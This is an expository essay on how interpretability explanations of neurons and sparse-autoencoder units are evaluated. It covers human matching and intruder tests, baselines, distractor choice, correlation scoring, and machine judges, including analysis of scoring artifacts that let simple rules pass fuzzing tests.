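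Méloux and colleagues ran such a search without any correction. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights and checked many directions in its layers for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the 5% threshold. The researchers expect a correction to remove these and consider them the easy case. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

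If people can get 60% right on a unit by elimination alone, then with enough trials that unit will pass any test against 50%, however strict. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this, because the correction only guards against high scores that come from luck. The experimenter has to compare the score with the measured baseline instead of 50%.

### How many explanations were faithful to begin with?

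Even after an experimenter has dealt with these problems, the probability that a passing explanation is faithful depends on how common faithful explanations are and how often unfaithful ones pass. An unfaithful explanation can pass without luck or elimination. If a unit responds to fur and the explanation is "dogs", people who look for dogs will usually pick the right photograph, because dogs are furry.

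Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 explanations, 400 are faithful. Faithful explanations pass 95% of the time and unfaithful ones 70% of the time, so 380 faithful and 420 unfaithful explanations pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an explanation which has passed is faithful is

$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.40\times 0.95}{0.40\times 0.95 + 0.60\times 0.70} = \frac{380}{800} \approx 48\%$$

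The probability that an explanation is faithful was 40% before the test, so passing hardly changes it. Failing is much more informative. Of the 200 explanations that fail, only 20 are faithful, which lowers the probability to 10%.

To make a pass stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful, the experimenter has to make the test harder for unfaithful explanations to pass. If they passed 20% of the time instead of 70%, the probability that a passing explanation is faithful would rise from 48% to 76%. Getting every faithful explanation to pass would raise it only from 48% to 49%.

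## Can the choice of examples make the match too easy?

An unfaithful explanation passes a matching test when it leads people to the same answers as the unit's activations, and how often that happens depends on the examples. The experimenter chooses the units, the queries, the distractors and the photo collection that the queries and distractors come from. Any of these choices can make the test easier, even unintentionally.

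### Hand-picked units

Borowski and colleagues checked the sceptics' complaint about hand-picking by comparing the nine easy-looking channels in their first experiment with the 36 random ones. They took seven of the nine from an overview by Olah and colleagues and chose the other two themselves. People did slightly better on the nine than on the random channels, but the difference was not significant when the references were photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). Pooling the two kinds of reference made it significant (p = 0.035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small.

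This is only mildly reassuring. All nine channels came from the same type of branch, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between branches. People also averaged 92% with photographs, which left little room for higher scores on the hand-picked channels. A harder test might show a larger difference between the two groups.

A channel that looks interpretable to a researcher may not look interpretable to other people. Before the main trials, participants saw synthetic images for three channels from the published overview, next to photographs that strongly activate the same channels. They rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation, from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and were roughly neutral on average.

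### Queries from further down the ranking

The choice of queries had a much larger effect. In Zimmermann and colleagues' main experiment, the strong references came from the 180 pictures that activated a unit most, and the strong queries came from the next 20. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million, so every strong query was in the top 0.02%.

They then repeated the experiment with less extreme queries for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on 400 million web images. The strong queries now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, and the weak queries came from the corresponding percentiles at the low end. The references stayed the same.

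A picture at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does, but scores with photographs dropped drastically at this first step. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic images, people were close to chance at the 99th percentile, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not test harder conditions.

Almost every unit became harder to match, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to the unit's score on the easy version. Some of the variation must be noise, since each unit's score is based on only 30 answers. Still, a researcher who used the easy test to list well-understood units could not assume that they would stay well understood on more ordinary pictures.

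Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions were unfair. They would be if a unit had a separate cluster of very strong responses with a different cause from its weaker ones, because the references would then illustrate one behaviour and the queries another. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expect a unit to behave in much the same way across that range.

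A low score on harder queries is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong about a unit's strongest activations. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, each with about 0.1% of the pictures. If a unit responds to only one category, pictures at the 99th percentile of its activations already lack the pattern, so even someone who understood the unit perfectly would have to choose between two pictures without it. A low score is good evidence that the explanation doesn't help people predict weaker activations, and a score of 80% on the easy version doesn't show whether it does.

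### Ruling out the monkey

How easy the match is depends on the wrong option as much as the right one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, describe a trial much like the corn example, in which people can answer correctly just by seeing that the neuron is not a monkey detector.

They trace the problem to drawing examples from all of ImageNet. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the pictures that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least will show other things, such as dogs. People can then sort the queries by kind of animal without noticing the scales.

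Colin and colleagues came across this shortcut while investigating whether people find neurons harder to match than directions that combine many neurons. To find such directions, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called non-negative matrix factorisation. For each neuron they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer in a table $A$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

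$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ gives the strength of each direction in each input. The researchers kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of the 300 photographs.

Colin and colleagues first ran the usual matching test on 80 units of a ResNet-50, with one group of people for the neurons and another for the directions. In the second experiment, they matched the weak references to the strong ones. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched the 400 least activating pictures for nine with the same labels. If there were too few, they moved up as many as four levels in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so that a husky could be matched with another sled dog or, further up, with any dog. They left out one unit for which they found no match.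 The third experiment applied the same procedure to VGG16, an older network.

They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully.

| Experiment | Network | Weak references | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet-50 | Not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second | ResNet-50 | Matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Third | VGG16 | Matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

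The 95% intervals are about 1.5 points either way, and the directions beat the neurons significantly in all three experiments.

Matching scores changed little, falling by 2.6 points for neurons and rising for directions. It seems more likely that most of the shortcut was still available than that few people had been using it. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and report "only partial success" in removing it. The 60% baseline for ResNet-50 also suggests that elimination helps participants on this network.

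The matching may also work worst where the shortcut is easiest. A fish-scale neuron will have few fish among its 400 least activating pictures, so the closest matches will be more general, perhaps other animals, and the weak references could again be dogs.

The comparison between neurons and directions also depends on which directions were chosen. Colin and colleagues compared each neuron with one of ten directions, the one that dominated in the photographs activating that neuron most strongly. They argue that a random direction might be noise, and that choosing the direction most important to the network's decisions would have biased the comparison towards directions. But the result applies only to dominant directions, each learned from images that strongly activated one neuron. It doesn't show how well people would do with a dictionary learned from all of a layer's activations.

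The choice of unit can change which network looks more interpretable. People did better with ResNet-50 than with VGG16 on directions (p = 0.016), but the difference on neurons was not significant. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions are spread over more neurons. If so, testing single neurons puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

### A different collection of examples

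Top-activating examples depend on the collection they are drawn from. If an experimenter ran the mesh channel from the waffle example on photographs of city streets, the strongest examples might all be fences and grilles, while on photographs of food they might be waffles and lattice pies. The explanations "fence" and "waffle" would each pass a matching test on their own set of photographs, because the queries come from the same collection as the references.

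In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to share one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They attribute this partly to the narrow range of English sentences in any common dataset, and recommend testing explanations on several datasets.

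ImageNet has its own biases. More than 100 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so a channel that responds to fur will tend to have dogs among its top pictures simply because ImageNet has so many of them. Borowski, Zimmermann, Colin and their colleagues took their reference photographs and queries from ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues did so even for networks trained on web pictures, whose units might respond more strongly to things that ImageNet lacks. None of these experiments tested whether people could apply what they had learned to pictures from elsewhere.

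### A "dog" label on a husky unit

Even a perfect set of top examples leaves out half of what an explanation should get right. Suppose that a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 1,000 dogs, of which 100 are huskies, and that a unit fires on every husky and on nothing else. Someone looks at the top examples and labels the unit "dog". There are two ways to score this label:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{pictures that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{pictures that activate the unit}} = \frac{100}{100} = 100\%$$

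$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pictures that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{pictures that fit the label}} = \frac{100}{1{,}000} = 10\%$$

Every picture that activates the unit shows a dog, so the label has perfect recall. But 900 of the 1,000 dog pictures don't activate the unit, and someone who looks only at the top examples won't see them.

Researchers who evaluate text labels often show people the pictures that most strongly activate a unit and ask how well the label describes them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only recall, a point they credit to earlier work. This method doesn't test whether the label fits weaker activations, or whether everything that fits the label activates the unit.

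A matching test can do better, but only if some of the distractors are dogs. Say that a share $d$ of them are. A person who believes the label will choose correctly whenever the distractor is not a dog and will have to guess when it is, so the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

Of the 49,900 pictures that don't activate the unit, 900 show dogs. If the experimenter draws distractors at random from these pictures, $d$ is about 1.8% and the wrong label scores 99%. With the same people, unit and label, the score falls to 50% if every distractor is a dog of another breed.

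The most useful distractors are therefore pictures that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit. They can lower the pass rate of unfaithful explanations, which made a large difference in the Bayes example above. The matched references of Colin and colleagues are a step in this direction, but they match the kinds of object in the strong references, and a person may have something else in mind.

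A label can also be too narrow. If a unit fires on all dogs but most strongly on huskies, the top examples may all be huskies, and the label "husky" will seem to fit perfectly. If a tenth of the dogs are huskies, the label has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. Dogs of other breeds wouldn't help as distractors, since they activate the unit too. To detect the problem, the experimenter would have to use one as the strong query, paired with something that isn't a dog, and would find such queries further down the activation ranking.

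### Checking a label against all the activations

One way to avoid the problem is to stop choosing examples from the ends of the ranking. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of their paper, Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng score a text label by its correlation with the unit's activations over the whole collection:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

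Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on picture $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the picture fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. If the husky unit activates at 1 on huskies and 0 on everything else, "husky" scores 1 and "dog" only 0.31.

People supply the $c_i$ by looking at a label and 15 pictures and selecting the pictures that fit the label. They don't choose between two candidates, so they can't answer by elimination. But they also don't have to work out the pattern themselves, so the experiment no longer measures whether they could have understood the unit from its examples.

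Labelling every picture is expensive. Labelling all 50,000 for one unit and one explanation would cost about 600 dollars, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost a million. A small random sample would not help much either, because 180 random pictures from the collection above would have a 70% chance of including no huskies.

Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which means drawing the informative pictures more often and correcting for it afterwards. The best scheme draws each picture in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation:

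$$q^{*}(x_i) \propto \left|\frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right|$$

The $c_i$ are unknown at this stage, so SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, provides rough estimates. To allow for SigLIP's errors, the sampling scheme gives uniform sampling a weight of one fifth. A picture that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. The method needs about 13 times fewer pictures for the same accuracy.

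Careless answers are the other problem. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that Mechanical Turk workers answer wrongly about 23% of the time. Their estimate in the 2025 version was 13%, for five neurons chosen for unambiguous concepts such as lizards. At a 23% error rate, one person going through the whole collection would correctly mark 77 huskies and wrongly mark about 11,500 other pictures.

Several people therefore rate each picture, and Oikarinen and colleagues combine the ratings with Bayes' rule instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose that a picture has a 5% chance of fitting the label before anyone has seen it, and that two out of three people say it fits. The probability that it does is

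$$\frac{0.05\times 0.77^2\times 0.23}{0.05\times 0.77^2\times 0.23 + 0.95\times 0.23^2\times 0.77} \approx 15\%$$

A majority vote would have counted this picture as a definite match. Even if all three people agreed, the probability of a match would be only 66%. In the preferred version of the method, SigLIP's estimate for each picture replaces the fixed 5%. Combining ratings this way cuts the number of ratings needed per picture to about a third.

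In total, the cost of the main study fell roughly 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 for each neuron-explanation pair. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and each neuron had one explanation from each of five automatic methods. Three people rated each of 180 pictures per explanation.

Linear Explanations produced the best labels. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, but in this study it could use only one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it was the only method of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect writes its descriptions from the top-activating pictures, and MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit pictures to test possible descriptions.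 Neither beat the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because both focus on highly activating pictures, which makes their descriptions too specific, such as "husky" for a unit that fires on all dogs.

The scoring may have favored the winner, Linear Explanations. The version in the study learns its labels from SigLIP, which also guided the choice of pictures and supplied the starting probabilities for the ratings. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave every picture the same starting probability instead, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance.

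Even the best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that explanations, or the networks themselves, need to improve. That may be too harsh on the explanations, because a yes-or-no label cannot capture differences in activation among the pictures that fit it or among those that don't. If a unit's activations formed a bell curve and a label picked out exactly the top 1% of pictures, the correlation would be only 0.27. For the top 0.1%, the size of one ImageNet category, it would be 0.11. Real activations can have longer tails, which raise the highest correlation a label can reach, but that maximum will differ from unit to unit. The correlation is therefore better suited to comparing two labels for the same unit than to judging whether either one is good.

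## How are matching tests done on language models, and can a machine replace the person?

Human ratings for a million units would cost more than $2 million at the $2.16 per explanation that Oikarinen and colleagues reached. Researchers who study language models therefore leave most of the judging to another language model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate. In OpenAI's simulation method from 2023, a model reads a label and predicts the unit's activation on every word of a text. The other system, from the research group EleutherAI, asks the model simpler questions and costs far less. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million units of the language model GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

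A machine judge is useful only if its choices match people's and both sets of choices depend on what the unit does.

### Finding the text that does not belong

The intruder test began with topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) wanted to measure whether these topics mean anything to people. Mayhew (2013) lists the steps in a presentation of the same title. The experimenter takes a topic's five most probable words, adds a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and shuffles them. A person then has to find the added word, called the *intruder*. In "striker, penalty, mortgage, league, goal, referee", the intruder, "mortgage", is easy to find. Because the intruder is common in another topic, people can't find it just by looking for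 a rare word. Chang and colleagues were surprised to find that models that better predict unseen documents may have less meaningful topics.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses passages instead of single words. Each trial has five passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Four activate the unit. The fifth, the intruder, activates other units but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, so nominal chance is 20%. The software marks the tokens on which the unit is active. The intruder has no such tokens, so the software marks randomly chosen ones, matching the average number marked in the other passages, rounded down.

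Paulo and Belrose's test uses no written labels. They object that labelling adds choices, such as how many examples the labelling model sees, that affect the score. They also doubt that a unit must have a short verbal description to be interpretable, and count it as interpretable if a person can tell activating passages from the rest. Their test therefore mainly measures coherence, and a high score doesn't support any particular label.

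Each unit's activating passages are sorted into ten groups (deciles) by how strongly they activate it, and all four activating passages in a trial come from the same decile. A unit's score is the average over the deciles, so unlike scores in the standard photograph test, it doesn't depend only on extreme examples.

Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, on 105 SAE units from four layers of a small language model, with 10 to 20 trials for a typical unit. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the units and below 30% on one in seven. Paulo and Belrose (2025) had reported nearly the same figures for 56 units.

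To compare 64% with the scores for photographs, we can use the earlier correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{0.64 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 55\%$$

Someone who knew the answer on 55% of two-choice trials and guessed on the rest would be right 78% of the time, about as often as the crowd workers who matched photographs. Luck is much less of a problem with five options. Someone who guesses on every trial will get at least 8 of 10 right on about 0.008% of units, compared with 5.5% with two options.

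Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower on the weakest decile than on the strongest, but still well above chance, and the most interpretable units stayed above 75% in every decile. Accuracy dropped more steeply for photographs at the 99th percentile, but those photographs may lack the channel's pattern, whereas the deciles contain only passages that activate the SAE unit, which is inactive on most text.

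In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the unit, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a unit responded to one thing and were simply on or off, passages from different deciles would look alike and a judge would score about 20%. The language model Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most units have more than one meaning, are not simply on or off, or both. With the deciles reversed, the model scored about 13%, worse than guessing. This is probably because the strongest passage shows the pattern most clearly, so a judge looking for the one that doesn't fit picks a weaker passage.

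### How well machine judges agree with people

On the same 105 units, scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The human scores were mostly higher, which Paulo and Belrose consider good news because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Scores from several other large models agreed with the human scores nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores.

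Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.87 on a set of 40 units, and Claude agreed with them at 0.86 and 0.69. These numbers are rough because each unit had only three to five trials. The human raters had also designed the test, so the results don't show how closely a machine would agree with lay people. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, describes a suitable way to test this, in which human annotators get the same passages as the machine judge and similar instructions.

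A machine judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the units. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran the intruder test on a model that predicts protein structure, using stretches of 33 amino acids instead of passages. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at first scored 17% on 20 units already known to respond to particular amino acids, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without those known units, they point out, the low score would have looked like evidence that the units were uninterpretable.

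The judge also relied heavily on a simple property, the identity of the marked amino acids, a problem the fish-scale neuron had too. On the main set of 141 units, the judge found the intruder in 34.3% of trials, while a program that only compared which amino acids were marked found it in 36.3%. In 150 trials the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as that of the other four stretches, and there the judge scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook probably made this worse by telling the judge to start from the identity of the amino acids. They recommend using intruders that match on identity to test whether a judge recognises context.

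### Detection and fuzzing

To test whether a text label is right, the judge has to read it. EleutherAI's two tests, *detection* and *fuzzing*, both give the judge a label and a batch of passages. In detection, the judge decides which passages activate the unit. Each unit has 50 activating passages, five from each decile, and 20 random ones that don't activate it. In fuzzing, every passage activates the unit and has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. The software marks five passages per decile correctly and two incorrectly.

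Neither test is a forced choice, because the judge can accept all the passages in a batch or none. A judge that accepted everything in the detection test would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%. To avoid rewarding this, researchers report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. Accepting everything then scores 50%. In fuzzing, the same formula applies to correct and incorrect marks.

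Fuzzing should show whether the judge accepts a passage for the right reason. Suppose the label is "names of fruit" and the passage is "she put the apple in her bag". The judge should accept the passage if "apple" is marked and reject it if "bag" is marked. But EleutherAI found that its judge did badly on incorrectly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were random. EleutherAI suggests that the task may be too hard for the model. A judge that mostly ignored the marks and checked whether the passage mentioned fruit would fail in the same way.

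Across Paulo and Belrose's 105 units, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection scores also depend on how well a model wrote the labels, so a low correlation may be partly due to poor labels. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between the average of its two scores and simulation scores.

Random passages are a weak test of a label that is too broad, just as random photographs were a weak test of "dog" for the husky unit. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". To show that the label "the word stop" is too broad, the distractors would have to contain "stop" in other contexts.

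EleutherAI finds such passages automatically by looking for similar units. Each SAE unit has a decoder direction, the pattern it adds when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. Two units with a small angle between their directions often respond to related things, so passages that activate one can serve as distractors for the other. For the "stop" unit, a neighbour might respond to "stop" in "bus stop". A passage that activates both units cannot serve as a distractor, so the experimenter must also check the original unit's activation. EleutherAI treated its results with this method as preliminary because it had not fully accounted for units that are active on the same passages.

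### Image similarity in place of a person

A program can take the two-choice test on photographs without putting anything into words. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose the query that most resembled any one of the strong references. They measured its agreement with Zimmermann and colleagues' crowd workers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest agreement was 0.71, in the early layers of a ResNet-50.

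Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an earlier version of their comparison of 835 networks, replaced it with DreamSim. This is a similarity model whose developers had tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike. The program compares each query $q$ with all the strong references $E^+$ and all the weak ones $E^-$, and takes the average similarity $s$ to each set. For each query it then computes

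$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

and turns the difference between the strong query $q^+$ and the weak query $q^-$ into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)\right)/\tau}}$$

The *Machine Interpretability Score* of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The constant $\tau$ controls how quickly a difference in similarity becomes certainty, and Zimmermann and colleagues chose it to match the range of human scores on 5% of the units. (Their formula multiplies by a constant of 0.16 instead of dividing. No score could then exceed 0.66, yet they report scores of 0.99, so the formula here divides by 0.16.)

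In the mesh example, suppose the waffle's average similarity is 0.5 to the nets and fences and 0.2 to the skies and snowfields, and the seal's averages are 0.15 and 0.45. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for the waffle and −0.3 for the seal, and $p$ is about 98%.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the machine score against the human answers from the nine-network study. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. Because each unit's human score rests on about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 on single units. They then used the machine score to predict how well people would do on untested units. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random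 units.

The program replaces human raters about as well as any substitute could. It only measures which pictures look alike, without forming an idea of what the unit detects, yet it accounts for nearly all the differences between units in human scores that aren't noise. People may well do more than compare pictures, but their scores barely reflect it. The program also has the human test's limitations, including the extreme queries, and even an untrained network scores well above chance.

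Paulo and Belrose built something similar for text, using a small model that places passages with similar content close together. Its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.42, but at 0.78 after they trained it on passages from other units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn images into text instead. One model captions each patch of an image, a language model infers a label from the captions and activations, and a language model uses the label to predict activations on other images. They supported the resulting score with a user survey. The standard measures of SAE quality did not correlate with this score or with one another, so none of them is an obvious substitute for a judge who looks at examples.

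### Scoring well without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a rule that ignores both the label and the text could do on fuzzing. Chen took 500 random SAE units of GPT-2 from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and scores for such units, along with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs by machine judges. In these runs, the wrongly marked passages are ones that don't activate the unit.

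The software cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was ninth in 91.3% of these passages. The ninth token was usually marked. Marks in non-activating passages almost never fell on the ninth token. Accepting a passage whenever its ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the machine judges.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, however, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version had produced them. The marks in activating passages follow from stored activations, but their positions in the other passages depend on a random seed that Chen could only infer. When Chen assumed random positions instead of relying on the inferred seed, the rule scored 0.880, about as expected, since an average of 3.6 marks among 17 positions would include the centre 21% of the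 time. The rule then beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage.

A second rule, which doesn't depend on the seed, rejects passages with the number of marks the software gives non-activating ones, and it scored 0.969. The software put an average of 3.6 marks in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones, because it used different thresholds for the two.

| Stored fuzzing runs | Centre rule | Count rule | Machine judges |
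|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rebuilt marks | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, random positions for the wrong marks | 0.880 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2, rebuilt marks | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The 27 Gemma 2 runs, which cover 12 units, use longer passages where the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule fails but the count rule still works. In the version of EleutherAI's software that Chen examined, the peak is no longer in the centre by default, but every non-activating passage has a mark in the same position. A rule that rejects passages with that mark scored 0.978. None of these rules can be used in detection, because it shows passages without marks.

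Chen also found a cue in OpenAI's simulation data, where the five passages that most strongly activate each neuron come first in the file. Predicting activity only on those five passages gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it can't have used this cue.

To check whether the fuzzing judges followed the centre rule, Chen looked at the few passages where the centre mark and the correct answer disagree, 16 for each of three judges. Eleven were activating passages without a mark in the centre, and the judges accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. Five were non-activating passages with a centre mark, and every judge rejected all five. The judges therefore went against the centre rule in 14 or 15 of 16 cases, which suggests they didn't rely on it, but the sample is very small and the five rejections depend on the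 inferred seed. It is harder to rule out that the judges used the count rule. They did somewhat better on units where that rule worked well (rank correlations of about 0.3), though this could also happen if units with sharply defined responses are easier for both the judges and the rule.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the judge beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and loses its advantage when the experimenter swaps in another unit's label. The first condition seems stricter than necessary. If a judge falls to chance with the wrong labels, it must have been using the right ones, even if a rule that ignores labels would have scored higher. Chen did not rerun the stored judges with shuffled labels, which would have been the most direct test.

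Inflated scores could still rank units in the right order. Chen checked this for simulation with a commercial model called Jev, on 49 units. The average correlation between Jev's simulated activations and the real ones was 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on passages cut at random points, but the two rankings of units were similar (0.73). With shuffled labels, the score on the randomly cut passages fell to 0.013, so Jev's simulations clearly depended on the labels. The drop from 0.478 to 0.331 may also reflect other differences between the two sets, such as passage length.

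### A limit on such rules, and a remedy

Chen also proves how much a rule can gain from the marks alone. Let $q_+$ be the probability that the rule accepts an activating passage and $q_-$ the probability that it accepts a non-activating one. Its balanced accuracy is then

$$\text{BA} = \frac{q_+ + (1 - q_-)}{2} = \frac{1 + (q_+ - q_-)}{2}$$

The difference $q_+ - q_-$ can't exceed the *total variation distance* between the marks in the two kinds of passage. This distance, $\text{TV}$, is the largest gap in probability between them for any property of the marks, such as "the ninth token has one". Therefore

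$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

If 97% of activating passages and 1% of the others have a mark in the centre, the gap is 0.96, and a rule that classifies passages by whether they have a central mark scores 98%. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, the gap is zero and any rule based on the mark's position scores 50%.

To fix this, the experimenter can mark each non-activating passage at positions copied from a random activating passage for the same unit. Chen derived this method but did not build items with it. Jedryszek and Crook successfully used a very similar method in their protein test. When they placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule based only on finding an unmarked centre identified the intruder 80.4% of the time. When they copied the marks from the unit's real activations, a rule based only on mark positions scored 20.4%, almost exactly chance.

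One small cue remained, because the copied marks could come from a different decile and differ in number. Their judge seems to have used this cue. It was right 48% of the time when the intruder's number of marks stood out and 32% of the time otherwise, and the difference also held within units. Machine judges can therefore respond to such cues, though Chen's few test cases show little sign of it.

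### Could a person use the same cues?

A person could easily tell two marks from four. The centre mark is less obvious in a single fuzzing passage, but someone who got feedback after every answer, as Borowski and colleagues' participants did, might learn it within a few dozen trials. The order of the passages would help only if the experimenter kept the strongest ones first.

People can use cues more easily in the intruder test because they don't have to know in advance what a cue means. They are looking for the odd one out, so they can pick a passage just because its marks are oddly placed. Random marks also tend to land on words like "the" and "of", while a unit's real activations may all be on verbs or place names. Copying the positions of the marks doesn't solve this problem, and Chen's limit doesn't cover it, because the limit applies only to rules that ignore the words.

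Paulo and Belrose saw the same random marks as their machine judges and knew how the software had placed them. They shuffled the units so they would not remember earlier examples, but shuffling doesn't remove a cue that all units share. Such a cue could have raised the agreement between people and machines if it was more obvious for some units than for others. It can't have revealed the answer for every unit, since one in seven scored below 30%.

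None of these studies measured how well people do from the marks alone. Chen and Jedryszek and Crook had no human raters, and Paulo and Belrose had no control like the photograph test's trials without references. An experimenter could run the intruder test on people with every word replaced by a blank of the same length and the marks left in place. Any score reliably above 20% would then have to come from the layout of the passages.

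## What does it show when people can predict a model's answers from an explanation?

Tests of single units don't cover a model's output, which is what most users care about, such as whether it will approve a loan or call a film review positive. Experimenters can test an explanation of the whole model by asking people to predict its answers. The usual measure is the *simulatability gain*, which is people's accuracy with the explanation minus their baseline accuracy without it. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the same difference. Accuracy means agreement with the model, even when the model is wrong. The baseline matters even more here than for single units, because people often know the right answer and models usually give it. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict 80% of its answers without an explanation.

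### A careful design with few clear gains

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to rule out this shortcut and several others. The experiment used explanations of two small classifiers. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version twice, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

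The explained examples were never the test items, because some explanations include the model's predicted probability and so reveal its answer. The model's predictions were correct for half the test items, so a participant who always chose the correct label would score 50%. Without this balance, they would have scored about 81% on reviews and 83% on incomes, the accuracies of the two classifiers. Participants also had to answer every item. If they could skip items, an explanation that applied to very few inputs would seem effective, because people would answer only when it applied.

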